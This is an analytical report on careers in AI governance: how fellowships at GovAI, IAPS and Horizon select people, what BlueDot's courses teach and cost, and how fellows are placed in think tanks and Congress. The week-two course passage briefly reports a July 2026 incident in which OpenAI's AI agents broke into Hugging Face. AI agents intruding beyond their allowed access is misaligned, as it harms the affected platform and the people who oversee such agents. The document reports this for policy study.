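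Horizon could largely settle the question by anonymously surveying applicants, finalists and fellows. If the share who are worried about catastrophe rises at each stage, the process favours them in practice. The reason could be innocent, since worried applicants might have read more about AI, but Horizon would know that the increase needed explaining.

### What each selection step predicts

Psychologists judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the method does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks people perfectly. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of these studies and found the highest correlation, 0.42, for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples,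 0.31 for reasoning tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. In a well-known 1998 review, the figures were 0.51 for reasoning tests and 0.26 for reference checks. The 2022 figure for reasoning tests is lower mostly because Sackett and colleagues thought earlier researchers had overcorrected their data.

None of these numbers is high. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance, and the studies covered ordinary jobs and usually measured success by a supervisor's rating. A funder can reasonably use these results to predict who will write clear memos on time, but not who will be working on AI catastrophe in three years.

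Still, the figures support GovAI's approach. Candidates send a written application, and those who pass the first cut take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes. The next round is a paid remote work test, and GovAI interviews people and calls their referees only after that. Combining several imperfect measures of different abilities should work better than relying on any one of them. Interview format matters a lot, judging by the gap between 0.42 and 0.19, but GovAI, IAPS and Horizon don't state in their calls for applicants whether they use fixed questions. The process also needs someone who can run it well. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that organisations in the field too often give recruitment to staff with no background in it.

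After a programme selects its fellows, host offices make their own choice, but few candidates drop out at this step. All 15 finalists in Open Philanthropy's first class found posts, and Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100 per cent. Older schemes were also in demand. TechCongress received seven offers for each fellow in 2020, and in 2019 a hundred offices were interested in the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Open Philanthropy. When offices compete for fellows, nearly everyone a programme admits will get a job, so the programme's selection largely determines who ends up in a post. IAPS gives the mentors who will supervise the work the final say over which fellows they take.

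### How each rule goes wrong

Applicants can rehearse what they say about their concern for AI risk. Open Philanthropy's 2021 statement of motivation was limited to 200 words, and applicants could read the funder's goals on its website before writing it. A chatbot can now write a good one in seconds. Interviewers can probe further, but a fluent speaker who has read the right essays may do better than a quieter person who has worked on the problem for two years.

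People who have hired for shared views disagree about how well it works. Two commenters on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* recalled striking examples of it working well and working badly in effective altruism organisations. One warned that employers sometimes mistake a person who professes to care about the mission for one who sincerely tries to do the job well.

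A narrow network is probably the more serious problem. When applicants and referees come from the same circle, a reference mostly confirms that the applicant belongs to it. People in the circle can also reject useful candidates because of their style. A commenter on the post about new talent had heard of several people who wanted to move into AI safety and were told they were too rigid and rule-bound, though those traits might be an advantage in a government office.

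The whole network can also fall out of favour at once. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. They may be right, but agencies could still refuse to hire all the fellows in a cohort whose CVs point to effective altruism.

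When programs select for expertise, failure is harder to notice, because able people take good jobs and do them well but never work on the problem the donor had in mind. At the Senate Commerce Committee, a Horizon AI fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing and research, and the committee then hired the fellow full time. The placement was a success by any ordinary measure, but it is unclear whether it reduced catastrophic risk.

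Experts can have group loyalties too. Many of the people who know AI best have worked for the companies that government may regulate, and some still have friends or shares there. Zwetsloot responds that some former employees are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there. Even so, a programme that worries about recruits' loyalty to people who share their views on AI risk should also ask about their loyalty to AI companies.

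Some of these failures are avoidable. A work test can ask applicants for a memo to a sceptical boss, arguing for or against licensing AI developers. Graders who don't know who wrote the memo can score its use of evidence, whatever its conclusion. Selectors can also ask what an applicant has read, written or built, since past work is harder to fake than a statement of belief. A programme can also direct a recruit's work rather than their views. IAPS normally places fellows in a supervisor's existing project, which leaves less room for their work to drift. Horizon has largely ruled out this approach by promising not to direct fellows to particular offices. A donor-funded body that did direct fellows to particular offices in Congress would face much harder questions about influence.

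### Two invented cohorts

Suppose a funder can pay for 20 fellows and selects them by one of two rules. All figures in this table are invented. "Severe risks" means catastrophic AI risk and dangers of similar size, such as engineered pandemics.

| Invented figures | Chosen for shared concern | Chosen for expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows selected | 20 | 20 |
| Placed with a host office | 15 (75%) | 18 (90%) |
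| Share of those placed who work on severe risks after three years | 60% | 33% |
| People working on severe risks after three years | 9 | 6 |

On these numbers, selecting for shared concern comes out ahead by nine to six, even though hosts turn away a quarter of that cohort. The concerned cohort would fall behind only if hosts took fewer than ten of its 20 members. Real programmes place nearly everyone, and if both cohorts were fully placed the lead would widen, with 12 from the concerned cohort and between six and seven from the other. Placement would reverse the result only if something like the present hostility to effective altruism spread to most host offices.

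The shares in the third row matter more, and they are the least certain. The expert cohort overtakes if more than half of its placed members end up working on severe risks, which a programme might achieve by choosing the posts carefully. The experts would also lead, by about eight people to seven and a half, if their share rose to 45 per cent and the concerned cohort's fell to 50. Good evidence on these shares is scarce. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service, but that covers work on any subject.

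Selecting for concern about AI risk can still be the better choice even if many recruits rehearsed their answers. Suppose some of the 15 placed members of the concerned cohort were pretending and drift away as readily as the experts do. The experts would come out ahead only if at least 12 of the 15 were pretending.

The result also depends on what the funder counts. If an expert on severe risks achieves more than one and a half times as much as a less qualified colleague, the six experts would achieve more than the nine concerned recruits. The expert cohort also has 12 placed members working on other subjects, compared with six in the concerned cohort. A funder who thinks a competent adviser on another subject is worth more than half as much as one working on severe risks should choose the experts. That includes a funder who simply wants government to understand technology, because they would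 value both kinds of adviser about equally.

The assumption about what the fellows would have done anyway is the one most likely to reverse the result. People who already worry about AI catastrophe may well enter the field without help. If five of the nine would have done so, but only one of the six experts, the programme has added four people under the first rule and five under the second. A funder who reports only how many alumni work on severe risks would miss this difference. The applicant survey suggested above would also help to estimate it, if the programme contacted the same people again three years later, including those it had turned down.

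## Introductory courses and career support for newcomers

A lawyer who moves into AI policy already knows how a statute gives an agency its powers, but probably not how companies test AI models or how little a good test score can prove. A scientist can usually read the test results, but may not know which agency could act on them or how to explain them to a busy official on one page. A generalist needs to learn the legal and technical basics, and then learn one subject, such as chip exports, better than the people around them.

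Universities often teach the technical, legal and social sides of AI to different students. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who learn to build systems, law students who learn compliance and social scientists who study the effects, with very little contact between the groups. It proposes a semester course that combines the subjects, but notes a lack of solid evidence about which teaching methods work.

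### BlueDot's governance course, week by week

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free course with six units that takes about 40 hours. For each unit, participants spend four to five hours on readings and exercises and two hours in a live online discussion led by someone who works in AI governance. They can do one unit a week or one a day.

The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* devotes the first week to checking claims. Participants study how evaluators test models and what the tests can miss. They also look at system cards, which are developers' reports on their own models, and at the work of outside groups such as METR. In the discussion, they act as members of a fictional, government-backed oversight board.

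Week two, BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, is about existing institutions. It opens with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants read an article that finds it "unclear" whether any law required anyone to report the break-in, and they consider who could have done anything about it. They learn to distinguish legal authority from the staff, access and technical skill needed to use it, since most institutions have only one of the two. Other readings cover companies' safety policies, China's use of standards in place of statutes, and opportunities for federal legislation through 2027.

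In week three, participants compare whole strategies. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* includes a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that sorts nine strategies by whether governments or private firms would be in control and how centralised that control would be. The report rates each on feasibility and on the risks of war, AI takeover and concentrated power. BlueDot Impact's *Face off* then compares a moratorium on frontier AI development with a plan that lets development continue under verified safety conditions. Participants look for the hardest thing each plan depends on and the worst way it could fail. They may reject both plans, but must then identify a shared assumption they don't accept and work out what follows from rejecting it.

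In the fourth week, the readings in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* cover what happens if AI greatly speeds up research, including research on AI. For *Governance Under Acceleration*, also from BlueDot Impact, each participant picks their favorite proposal, finds the first point at which it would fail, and writes a one-page brief on how to fix it and what drawbacks the fix would have. Someone who chose mandatory incident reports, for instance, might find that reports arrive faster than an agency can read them. An automatic pause would help, but it would give a great deal of power to whoever decides what triggers it.

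In week five, participants take a position on one contested question, such as whether developers should keep publishing the weights of more capable models, or who, if anyone, should slow frontier development. In the last week, BlueDot Impact has them write down what they now believe, which two or three uncertainties could change their minds, and what they can offer. They commit to one action within 30 days and a six-month plan, then ask others to argue that the plan is wrong.

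This is a demanding introduction to the arguments, but it devotes no unit to how Congress or an agency works day to day. A scientist who wants a job on Capitol Hill may learn more about that from GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program*, which takes about five hours a week from September to December 2026. Its past guest speakers include staff from the White House science office and people who helped draft state and federal proposals.

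BlueDot also keeps its course narrow on purpose. It has already decided which problems matter most, and it refers people interested in biased hiring software or corporate compliance elsewhere. "AI as Normal Technology" gives a very different forecast from most of the reading list, but it is optional. Discussion leaders would do well to assign it anyway, because many of the officials graduates hope to advise will find it more convincing than the core readings.

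### Admission, completion and cost

Most people start with a different course, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. The course takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks, in groups of about eight. It covers where AI is heading, what could go wrong and which line of work might suit the participant. In early 2026 BlueDot required this course for entry to its governance course, but by July it only recommended it. The current requirements don't include it, though BlueDot still advises some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks.

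In early 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting about 75 per cent of applicants to its governance course, mostly because it thought they wanted a different course. It looked for people who had already started working on frontier AI governance and could name something specific that they lacked. It rejected some applicants with impressive CVs who wrote three-word answers. Many others said they planned to "apply for fellowships" after the course, a plan BlueDot considers too vague.

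The most useful completion figures are old and come from a technical course. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session and 50 per cent completed a project, up from 36 per cent in the previous round. BlueDot rated 56 per cent of the submitted projects as high quality. If the governance course is similar, organisers should expect a substantial minority of participants to drop out before the end, and more if the course requires a long piece of writing.

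By July 2026, BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million since 2022 and trained more than 5,000 people. BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* mentions a new $25 million round to pay for expansion. If the total includes that round, the earlier work cost about $10 million, or around $2,000 a person. This estimate leaves out participants' time and could easily be off by half, but it is still about a hundredth of what Open Philanthropy granted per fellow for its first fellowship class. A course can therefore justify its cost with a much lower success rate.

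BlueDot Impact says it has now trained 12,000 people and that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. That percentage covers all its courses, including technical ones, and BlueDot decides which roles count. It also leaves out people who drop out. If only half of those who start a course finish it, the graduates who land such roles are about one in eight of those who started. In 2025 BlueDot reported a similar proportion, about 1,000 people in high-impact jobs out of 5,000 trained. At the cost estimated above, that comes to $10,000 a job. The true cost per job is higher if some of these people would have found such work anyway, which is likely because admissions favour people who are already active.

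A 2024 post by Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* reported that, among people who took the 2022 alignment course, the share working on AI safety rose from 5 to 37 per cent. The 25 per cent figure has no baseline, so nobody can tell how many of those people already had a suitable job when they enrolled.

In 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, several people running AI safety organisations said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough AI background for roles outside technical research to applicants who were talented or already had one to three years of relevant experience.

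### Mentors, introductions and bridging money

Horizon set up its AI Policy Career Accelerator to provide help from people in Washington, such as comments on a draft cover letter or warnings about congressional offices that treat interns badly. This help is much harder to find alone than BlueDot's readings, most of which a motivated person could find unaided. The current round runs online and part time from September 2026 to May 2027. Optional training in the first four to six weeks takes up to five hours a week, and the rest of the program usually takes under two.

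Horizon matches each participant with a mentor who has worked in policy, often a current or former Horizon fellow. Staff help with CVs, cover letters and writing samples, and advise on security clearances and immigration. They also tell participants about unadvertised jobs and introduce them to hiring managers, which gives newcomers the trusted recommendation that policy employers look for.

Participants can also ask Horizon for up to $100,000 each. The money can support them through an unpaid or low-paid policy job, pay for a course, or fund a move to Washington for a particular opening, and they don't need a job offer to apply. Horizon's example is a mid-career professional who needs support for a transition of three to twelve months. Horizon decides each request on its likely career benefit, so it would be risky to resign from a job expecting the full amount. BlueDot also offers career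 transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving a job to enter the field.

The accelerator requires no minimum education or experience, but Horizon cannot sponsor visas and generally expects participants to have the right to work in the United States. Selection can include an interview, a paid work test and references. The fellowship is a better fit for people who mainly want a full-time placement.

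People who aren't yet sure about policy can try it at a weekend workshop. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation held a three-day workshop in Washington in August 2026 and paid for travel and accommodation. The initial application took about 15 minutes. Horizon's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* advertised meetings with practitioners from the administration, Congress and think tanks, and time with hiring managers. The topics included research funding, export controls, jobs, free speech and child protection online, which are closer to Washington's daily business than BlueDot's topics.

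The 2025 workshop had 42 participants, and nearly 90 per cent said afterwards that they were more excited about a policy career. Excitement at the end of a free trip is weak evidence of the workshop's value, and an event that helps people decide whether to pursue policy should discourage some of them. Participants now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office, the government's AI testing centre, the Heritage Foundation and other institutions. Horizon doesn't say how many of the 42 hold such positions, or which of them were already heading for those institutions before the workshop.

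### Choices in designing a course

An open course reaches people whose ability isn't evident from an application, and its materials can serve more readers at almost no extra cost. Live discussion groups have more reason to select participants, because good discussion leaders are scarce and two people in a group of eight who haven't done the reading can spoil the session. BlueDot Impact gets some of the benefits of both approaches by selecting participants for its own groups and publishing its materials. Anyone may adapt the readings, exercises and discussion plans for a local group, provided they credit BlueDot and don't present the course as BlueDot's own. This allows a student society or government office to start a group quickly.

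Self-paced teaching suits people with irregular hours. In *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI*, Schiff and Shankar (2026) offer a three-credit online course at Purdue University with no fixed class times or prerequisites. A cohort is harder to schedule, but its members notice when someone falls behind and may later be useful colleagues. It is probably worth the inconvenience for a career changer with few contacts in policy. An experienced official who needs only the facts about AI may prefer the self-paced version.

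Universities can also combine several disciplines in one course. At Stanford, Persily, Reich and colleagues teach AI governance with four instructors from law, political science and computer science. A lawyer can hear a computer scientist disagree with a reading, which is difficult to arrange in a short course with one discussion leader. But a semester-long course is hard to fit around a job, and most people can't enrol at Stanford.

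The harder decision is whether participants should survey the field or finish one good piece of work. Aspen Policy Academy's *AI Civic Action Accelerator* is for people who have already chosen the second. They arrive with a partly developed proposal, perhaps on children's online safety or public participation in government, and improve it over six free part-time sessions. A finished proposal gives employers something to read, but working on it can also keep newcomers focused on the first problem they happened to notice.

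Whether an introductory course should focus on breadth or on writing a memo depends on what the participant already knows. A lawyer with ten years in export controls already has a subject and should finish the course with a memo on it. A recent graduate may gain more from breadth, then write the memo during a supervised research fellowship. A 40-hour course doesn't have enough time for both. BlueDot's one-page brief is a reasonable compromise, though it is too short to show an employer how someone handles evidence.

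### How courses fail, and how an organiser can tell

Course organisers first need to know whether students are doing the work. According to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, at the start of 2023 its staff did not know whether students read the material and did not track attendance. Within the year they had built a website where students tick off readings and a video system that records who attends. These tools identify students who drop out partway through, but they don't measure whether students can do tasks such as writing a memo.

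A course can also have a high completion rate but lead to few jobs, often because graduates still lack what employers want most. The hiring managers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently. For a senior policy post, that meant direct experience with government, a network there and a record of turning technical research into clear memos. A six-week course cannot supply these, but it can give AI knowledge to someone who is already nearly employable.

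An organiser can track whether participants find work by recording each person's job at the start and contacting everyone, including dropouts, six months after the course ends. The organiser should also ask where applications failed. Graduates who never get an interview probably need experience or introductions, so the organiser should recruit people further along in their careers or add mentors. Graduates who get interviews but then fail written tests need more writing practice. If the course ends with a personal plan, as BlueDot's does, the organiser can also check after 30 days whether participants have taken the action they promised. If few have, the six-month results are unlikely to be good.

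Course material also goes out of date, though more slowly than one might expect. Five of the six core readings in the December version of BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* were already in the March 2026 version. Between the two versions, BlueDot added an article on the Hugging Face incident and made an essay on missed policy opportunities optional. Week five was harder to keep current. The August outline in BlueDot's *Map it out* still marked three of the five contested questions as work in progress, the same three as in May.

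University approval is usually slower, but the Stanford instructors reserve the right to change readings until two weeks before a lecture. Other organisers could copy that rule and put a review date on every reading. They could also ask discussion leaders after each session which facts they had to correct. If two leaders correct the same page in one month, the organisers should replace it before the next group starts.

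## Research fellowships and junior posts at think tanks

After an introductory course, a newcomer usually still lacks published policy work and a supervisor who can vouch for it. A research fellowship or a junior think tank job can provide both. It also lets a senior colleague catch beginner's mistakes before an official reads them.

### What a junior researcher does

In the summer of 2026 CSET, the Georgetown think tank, advertised for several research analysts. The advertisement, *Research Analysts*, lists duties that include reviewing literature, building and analysing datasets, conducting research interviews, and co-writing reports under a senior researcher. Analysts also attend briefings around Washington and summarise them for colleagues, help to brief policymakers, and work on grant proposals and reports to funders.

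Most of these tasks have a counterpart in government. A congressional aide also has to summarise a hearing for someone who missed it, or find out before a meeting whether a claim in a lobbyist's handout is true. The main difference is that aides have less time, perhaps an afternoon rather than the months an analyst may have for a report. CSET expects some of its staff to move into government. When it advertised in 2024 for research fellows, who mentor analysts, it encouraged them to enter public service after their fellowships.

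Newcomers from universities often find writing for officials the hardest part, since an official wants to know who should do what. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation, published six memos by the first class of its AI safety fellowship. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduces them. One is a proposal for Congress to create a grant programme, coordinated by the federal cybersecurity agency, to help state and local governments deal with AI. A reader knows at once which body has to act and which would do the work. FAS estimates that each memo takes 7 to 12 minutes to read.

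Supervisors review fellows' work as it develops. Fellows at IAPS meet their mentor and a manager every week and present unfinished work to colleagues, while FAS provides professional editing. Outsiders also review some reports. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed a 2025 GovAI report on AI and bioterrorism and arrived at central estimates similar to the author's. Junior researchers who have been through this kind of review are better prepared to tell a committee lawyer where a number came from.

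### From a question to a policymaker

Besides its short fellowships, GovAI offers one-year visiting posts as Research Scholars. Amelia Michael, who became a Research Scholar in 2025, studied why American companies were increasingly interested in building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. That question is too broad for one report, because the answer could involve subsidies, energy prices, business deals or delays at home. Michael narrowed it to whether a data centre costs less to build and run in the UAE than in the United States, and compared a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre in each country.

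The December 2025 report found that total costs were similar in the United States and the Emirates. The United States had cheaper energy and an established industry, but higher construction costs and slower permits. If the estimates are right, companies are probably going to the Emirates for some other reason, such as subsidies or a hedge against American delays. This is useful to an official because a government that wants the data centres at home would respond differently to a foreign subsidy than to its own slow permits.

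Michael also explained that the figures were provisional, because nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the Emirates, and that the model left out differences in how long a large centre waits for a grid connection. Officials need to know both limits before they repeat the finding in public.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the cost of building data centres in the United States among the subjects GovAI engaged policymakers on that year. It doesn't name the officials or any decision that changed as a result. Officials seldom announce which memo persuaded them, so even when a project succeeds, the public record often includes nothing after the briefing.

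Amin Oueslati's 2024 project at IAPS concerned the Code of Practice that the European Union was preparing on how AI companies could meet their obligations under its AI Act. Oueslati, a former management consultant, led a partner organisation's contribution on assessing and reducing risks. That organisation, The Future Society, then hired him to represent it in the two working groups drafting those parts of the code, according to IAPS. Whether the drafters kept any of his wording is not public, but he took part while the text could still change, which few people who write reports get to do.

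### Length, pay and competition

GovAI's Washington fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field and settling on a proposal with a supervisor, then about ten weeks on the project. They can choose any topic relevant to AI policy. GovAI also considers part-time places for government staff and think tank researchers already in the city. The IAPS fellowship starts with two weeks in Washington for all fellows, who can then stay, work from London or work remotely from home. It offers a research track and an applied track for practical policy work.

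The FAS fellowship is for people who keep their day jobs. Fellows arrive with a policy idea, and FAS trains them to find the right moment for it, build a coalition and approach the people who could adopt it. They meet as a group twice a month and with a staff mentor once a month, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. The fellowship takes about 100 hours, plus a retreat in California and a closing event in Washington.

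RAND has a summer programme for graduate students and a separate grade of AI policy resident. Residents run large parts of a project and contribute to urgent analysis. The post is junior by RAND's standards, but *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* requires a PhD, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. CSET asks its analysts for a bachelor's degree and two years of research experience.

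| Programme | Length | Pay | Places and applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full time | $21,000 | 16 fellows in the summer 2026 class |
| IAPS, spring 2027 | 12 weeks, full time by default | $18,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | Up to 45 places |
| FAS, 2026–27 | 5 months, about 5 hours a week | $5,000 | 3,700 applicants |
| RAND summer associate | 12 weeks, full time | $32 an hour | 14 places in 2026 |
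| RAND resident | 3 years, renewable | $110,900 to $183,300 a year | Several cities |
| CSET research analyst | Staff post | $72,000 to $80,000 a year | Several posts in 2026 |

GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) is the source for its class size. IAPS pays senior fellows more, and they made up ten of the 28 people in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. The other 18 ranged from a second-year undergraduate to a British official with six years in government, so a newcomer may be competing with people who have already done the job.

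Stipends for three-month fellowships are reasonable. GovAI's is equivalent to $91,000 a year, which is more than CSET pays an analyst. The stipend itself has risen from the $18,000 in GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, and an IAPS fellow in Washington gets the same total as a GovAI fellow. But a fellow who moves to Washington for twelve weeks may need to find another job by the spring. More than half of the last IAPS class extended their fellowships by four to twelve weeks, which gives some of them a little longer to look.

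Competition is severe. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted 81 fellows in Washington and Britain (74 according to the director's introduction to the same report). That is about 220 applications for each of the 81 places, though some people probably applied more than once. FAS drew 3,700 applicants, according to its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). FAS's first class had six fellows, and even a class of 20 would mean 185 applicants for each place. Applicants can therefore learn very little from a rejection, and it is unwise to plan a career change around admission to a single programme.

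RAND's summer programme has better reported odds. Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month* reports several hundred applications a year and offers to fewer than 10 per cent of applicants. It puts a typical class at 40 to 50 students, but RAND (2026) welcomed only 14 this year, so the odds may have worsened. Places depend on which funded projects can take a student. Only two of the 14 were assigned to RAND's work on global and emerging risks, and most of the others joined defence projects. RAND says the programme mainly takes doctoral students but accepts master's students in fields such as engineering and computer science.

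RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which employs the residents, also has a fellowship open to undergraduates through mid-career professionals. The listing *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* gives a usual term of six months, renewable for up to three years, and American stipends from $40,000 to $200,000. Fellows must be able to get a security clearance, a condition that is only preferred for residents. An AI system wrote the listing, so applicants should check the terms with RAND.

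Work authorization rules limit foreigners' options. GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for its Washington fellowship, and CSET doesn't sponsor them for its analysts. IAPS can employ remote fellows in many countries, but they have to get their own visas for the first two weeks.

About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. As with BlueDot's job figures, some of those in governance jobs would probably have found such work without the programme.

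Three of the 12 fellows in the 2024 IAPS class did their projects with The Future Society, which then hired all three. The fellowship served as a three-month trial that cost the employer little. An applicant who mainly wants a job could therefore ask which mentors' organisations expect to hire, and give that as much weight as the research topic.

### Are there too many researchers?

Since 2025, some people in AI governance have argued that the field trains too many researchers and too few people who draft bills, run organisations, talk to journalists or lobby legislators. Most full-time fellowships select for research ability and reject nearly all applicants. Someone who would be a good researcher but an excellent organiser gets rejected, concludes that the field has no use for them, and either leaves or spends another year applying for research posts. The successful researchers gain the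 credentials that employers recognise. When a management job opens, a former research fellow can look more committed than an experienced manager from another industry and get the job.

Those who want more money for advocacy add that good ideas often fail for lack of follow-up. After a think tank publishes a sound proposal and briefs a few offices, somebody still has to turn it into bill text, find sponsors in both parties and go back to the offices that first said no. On this view, another report on the same subject adds little until more people do that work.

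GovAI opened an applied track in its London fellowship for summer 2026. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the people most in demand. GovAI's own hiring fits that description. During 2025 its research team grew from 11 to 17, while its annual report names 11 new operations staff, including a lawyer and two hiring specialists. Other programmes now train people to turn research into policy. Successif's free 17-week course, advertised in *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, covers legislation, regulation and advocacy, and participants write an opinion article.

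This is good evidence that think tanks need more managers and communicators, but weaker evidence about their need for people who draft policy, partly because the programmes define research differently. GovAI's examples of applied projects include a series of memos for an ongoing policy debate, and IAPS applied fellows have worked on policy memos. CSET would treat much the same work as a normal part of a research analyst's job.

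Defenders of research posts reply that people learn to draft and gain credibility in them. A 24-year-old advocate has little to offer a sceptical committee aide until they have published something like a careful report on data centre costs, which prepares them to answer questions the aide also faces. Defenders also say that an organisation can teach an analyst to manage people more easily than it can teach a manager to judge a technical argument. That seems right for someone who leads a research team, but it is much less convincing for a press officer or an events manager, who can rely on colleagues for technical judgement.

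Job outcomes are better evidence than applicant numbers of whether the field has too many researchers, since 220 applications for a place show what newcomers want and not what employers need. If there were far too many researchers, many GovAI alumni should be struggling to find work, yet most have longer-term jobs within a year. But some of those jobs may be in management or advocacy, and the 60 per cent figure doesn't separate them from research jobs. GovAI has now built a database of its alumni's careers, so it could publish the breakdown.

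Employers could report, for each vacancy, how many applicants were good enough to hire and how long the post stayed open. If research posts attract twenty such applicants and communications posts attract one, a funder should move money towards training communicators. If both attract about five, the current mix of funding is roughly right. Employers could also report how former researchers perform in non-research jobs compared with people hired from other industries.

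Comparing research and applied tracks would also help, but it would be slow. If 60 per cent of research fellows and 75 per cent of applied fellows were in policy jobs a year later, a study would need about 150 people in each track to detect the gap reliably. GovAI planned for around 100 fellows in 2026 and IAPS expects up to 45 in 2027. Even with fellows split equally between tracks, the two programmes together would need more than two years to enrol enough people, and then another year to measure job outcomes. The tracks also attract different people, so the result would be hard to interpret.

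Until such figures exist, funders have good reason to expand applied tracks, which probably cost little extra because they share offices, seminars and staff with the research fellowships. The case for closing research places to pay for advocacy is much weaker. Funders would first want evidence that research alumni are failing to find useful work, or are taking advocacy jobs and doing them badly.

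### What AI leaves for a junior analyst to learn

AI systems can now do much of what junior analysts have traditionally done, including finding and summarising papers, cleaning data and writing first drafts. The closest measured comparison is legal work. A randomised trial of AI tools on legal tasks, published in 2025 and involving GovAI researchers, found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks tested. If policy research saw the same gains, and all of them went into saving time, a ten-hour literature review would take about four to seven and a half hours. The models in the trial are now well out of date, so today's savings are probably larger.

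Employers' advertisements have barely changed in response. For its 2026 analyst posts, CSET still asked for skill in literature reviews and spreadsheets, and some familiarity with a statistical language such as Python or R. It did not ask for experience with AI assistants. RAND, hiring at a higher level, puts more emphasis on weighing safety against innovation and feasibility, interviewing stakeholders, and delivering good work quickly with little supervision. These skills are harder to automate, but people have usually learned them by spending a few years on the easier tasks.

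In Michael's data centre study, an AI system could collect construction and energy prices for both countries and build the cost model. A person would still have to decide that cost is the part of the question worth answering, notice that the model leaves out the wait for a grid connection, and judge whether that omission could mislead a particular official. A person would also have to learn things nobody has written down, such as which office is about to draft a bill.

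Trainees risk approving a fluent draft without having learned to see what is wrong with it. To guard against this, a supervisor can have a new fellow do the first literature review alone, then compare it with an AI-written one and trace every disagreement back to the original source. Later, the fellow can use any tools but has to defend a memo aloud, without notes, to a colleague who plays a hostile staffer. IAPS's weekly meetings and GovAI's work-in-progress sessions already leave room for such exercises.

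AI may also weaken the argument that research posts build credibility. A polished memo used to show that its author could read a difficult literature and write clearly, but people without those skills may now be able to produce one with AI. Employers will probably rely more on live interviews and on supervisors who watched the candidate work. That would make a fellowship's mentor more valuable and its published report less so, and it would hurt people who try to enter the field by writing on their own.

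There is no clear sign yet that think tanks want fewer juniors. GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25 to 50 per cent in 2026, and both GovAI and IAPS have increased their fellowship places. But growth in fellowships is weak evidence, because donors pay for the places and want to train people whether or not a think tank needs the labour. Salaried junior posts like CSET's are a better indicator, and a sustained fall in those would be a reason to worry. Someone choosing between two offers can compare them by asking how the last person in each post spent a typical week. The better job is the one where that person met officials and received detailed criticism of their drafts.

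## Placing fellows in legislatures and government agencies

A policy fellow works in a Senate office, often doing much the same job as its aides, while an outside organisation pays the salary. By contrast, an analyst at a think tank can brief an aide but has no say in what the aide does next. The fellowship arrangement gives a short-staffed office an expert it could not otherwise afford, but it also makes these fellowships the most distrusted part of the pipeline.

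By January 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was training another 35, its largest class so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon considered its staff capacity the main obstacle to growing further.

### Training and matching

Horizon applicants choose a track in executive agencies, Congress or think tanks. All fellows take the same training, but junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a recent graduate who wants to work in the Senate needs another programme or an ordinary entry-level job. Junior fellows also start with a six-month term instead of a year.

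Base pay for fellows has risen from $105,000 in 2023 to $113,000 for the 2026 class and $130,000 for 2027. Junior pay rose from $70,000 to $75,000 and then $78,000. With the benefits stipend, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving, a fellow in the 2027 class can cost $153,000 in the first year, not counting Horizon's staff time. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. It is not yet clear whether the 15 per cent rise in base pay for 2027 will do so.

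The training takes about ten weeks. Fellows learn how the federal government works and who the main players are, hear from guest speakers, and practise writing memos. At the closing weekend in Washington, they meet dozens of technology specialists from across the policy world, some of whom may help them find a host.

During matching, fellows and offices interview each other. Fellows decide which offices to approach, but Horizon's staff also look for likely matches and talk to hiring managers, so they have some influence over who meets whom. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the other way round. Starting at a think tank suits a scientist who wants time to learn policy before working at the pace of Congress.

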